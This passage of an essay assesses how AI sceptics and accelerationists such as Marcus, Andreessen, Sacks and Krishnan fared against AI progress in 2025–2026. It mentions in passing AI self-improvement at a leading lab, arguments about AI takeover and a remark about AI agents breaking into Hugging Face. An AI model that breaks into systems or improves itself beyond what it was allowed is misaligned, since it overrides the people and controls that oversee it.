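Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect general AI to arrive late either because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly or because they think the scores are a poor measure of real ability. Only people in the first group have to change their minds when scores jump. Marcus mostly belongs in the second, and he has proposed the same alternative, hybrid systems, since well before November 2024.

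He was less consistent about speed. In Booth's article of 21 November 2024, he said that AI had made some more progress since his 2022 warning, and then, "Now it seems like we are stuck." OpenAI announced o3 a month later. He has since explained that by a wall he had only ever meant uneven progress, which has some support in his 2022 essay. But "stuck" was a broader claim, and it proved wrong. His explanation leaves out that claim, which is a mild case of goalpost-moving.

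Marcus was also wrong about AI's progress in mathematics, as was nearly everyone else. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would make the kind of progress on open problems that Todd describes, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd gave that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

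Marcus's response to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was fairer than his critics might have expected. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) described the model as impressive and apparently "a genuine advance", though he called his view very tentative. He also found the model "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for years that AI needed explicit symbolic models of the world. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, the model had written itself compact symbolic notes on the state of each game and what each control did.

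Marcus can claim to have been right that such models are useful, but it is less clear whether he was right about how to build them. He thought neural networks alone would not be enough and developers would have to combine them with symbolic machinery. OpenAI credits Astra to pretraining, RL and alignment work. If OpenAI built a separate symbolic component into the system, that supports Marcus's view. If a network learned through training to write and use its own symbols, that partly supports his opponents, who expected useful structure to emerge from scale and practice. Marcus acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works, which is a reason to wait before declaring vindication.

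In an interview published on 7 November 2026, which Infobae describes, he made the broader claim that companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming since late 2023 but "nobody wants to admit it" because investors prefer a simple story. Programmers call this surrounding software a harness. It reads the model's requests, carries them out and decides what information the model receives next. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its coding assistant, Claude Code, which has more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of that code is infrastructure around a simple loop.

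Marcus counts all this as the hybrid he proposed, since he says symbolic AI "is, in reality, computer programming". He hasn't changed his definition, which already included computer programs in 2022, but it is so broad that almost any finished product will satisfy it. The number of lines of code is also weak evidence of where the ability comes from, since a program can need a lot of code to manage permissions while the model does the difficult thinking. A better test would be to run an old and a new model in the same harness, and the new model in an old one. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for businesses, gives Marcus some support. He says that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose its way, and he credits rules outside the model with correcting some of its usual failures.

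The accusation of secrecy is weak. OpenAI presented reasoning and pretraining as two separate lines of development in February 2025, and Nadella had already announced his new scaling law in a public talk.

Marcus's best defence is a bet that gives his opponents a clearer way to prove him wrong than most people on any side have offered. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks, including writing obituaries without invented facts, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus wins unless AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, and at the odds he offered, Brundage risks ten times as much as he does. On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. Some look closer than others, such as turning published mathematical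 proofs into a form that a computer can check. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has a version of the Riemann proof in 76,000 lines of Lean, a language made for that purpose.

His market forecast is harder to score. In February 2025 he told readers to expect a major correction, possibly soon. Mowshowitz mentions a steep fall in the market in November 2026, but it came in the same weeks as a run of mathematical results and warnings of superintelligence, so it is poor evidence for the theory that investors leave because models have stopped improving.

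The sceptics' record is therefore mixed. Marcus's central view survives largely because he never tied it to a particular pace of progress, but his predictions about pace mostly failed. Narayanan and colleagues, who had declined to call scaling dead, did better and have had little to retract.

### Sacks, Krishnan and Andreessen

Andreessen's claim is the easiest to check. In November 2024 he said that six models were hitting the same ceiling on capabilities, without limiting this to pretraining or naming another route to progress. The models passed that ceiling within weeks. By April 2026 he was comparing scaling laws to Moore's law and his argument no longer relied on a ceiling, which is closer to dropping the claim than to disguising it.

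Sacks made a better argument in August 2025, because he named observable signs of a rapid takeoff, such as one company pulling away from the rest and AI improving itself. So far he has been partly right. In November 2026 Mowshowitz was still writing about strong new models from both OpenAI and Google, and Google had joined Anthropic in producing mathematical proofs. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output, as he and most forecasters had expected. This fits Sacks's doubts about mass unemployment.

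But if METR's estimate is right, AI is already responsible for most of the recent acceleration at one leading company. A year earlier, Sacks could point out that nobody had seen this kind of self-improvement. It falls far short of the godlike intelligence he was mocking, but it is the mechanism that the people he mocked had warned about.

He sounded no less confident by then. In September 2026, before METR's report, he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" and that people could manage the risks. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he put the responsibility on companies: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." That is good advice, but in 2025 he had argued from evidence that the feared events weren't happening, and now he was saying who should prevent them. No benchmark could show that concern about AI isn't a panic.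 He didn't present the new argument as the old one, so he hasn't moved the goalposts, but he has given up the part of his case that could be tested.

Krishnan gave no date when he claimed that imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong," so he had none to move. Fifteen months later, several forecasters who had lengthened their own timelines during 2025 thought an automated AI researcher was likely within about a year. They may be wrong too, but one product in 2025 did not settle a question that serious people are still arguing about in November 2026.

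On the whole, the accelerationists declared victory too early more often than they moved the goalposts. Their camp now has two incompatible reasons for dismissing the doomers. Krishnan dismissed them because AGI was not close. Prakash Narayanan (not the Princeton researcher), a podcaster and former investor who once put e/acc in his online profile, expects AI to start improving itself within a year. Shapira reports in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that Narayanan nevertheless puts the chance of catastrophe at "literally zero". Narayanan thinks a market in which somebody has to pay for every data centre will stop any one AI from taking over, much as Sacks expects competition to do.

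Krishnan and Prakash Narayanan give different reasons, but they are different people, so neither has contradicted himself. An opponent of precautions who used Krishnan's reason in 2025 and Prakash Narayanan's in 2027, without mentioning the change, would be moving the goalposts. Prakash Narayanan's own claim has a different fault. He told Shapira that he expects events "way, way crazier" than AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, and that none would raise his estimate above zero.
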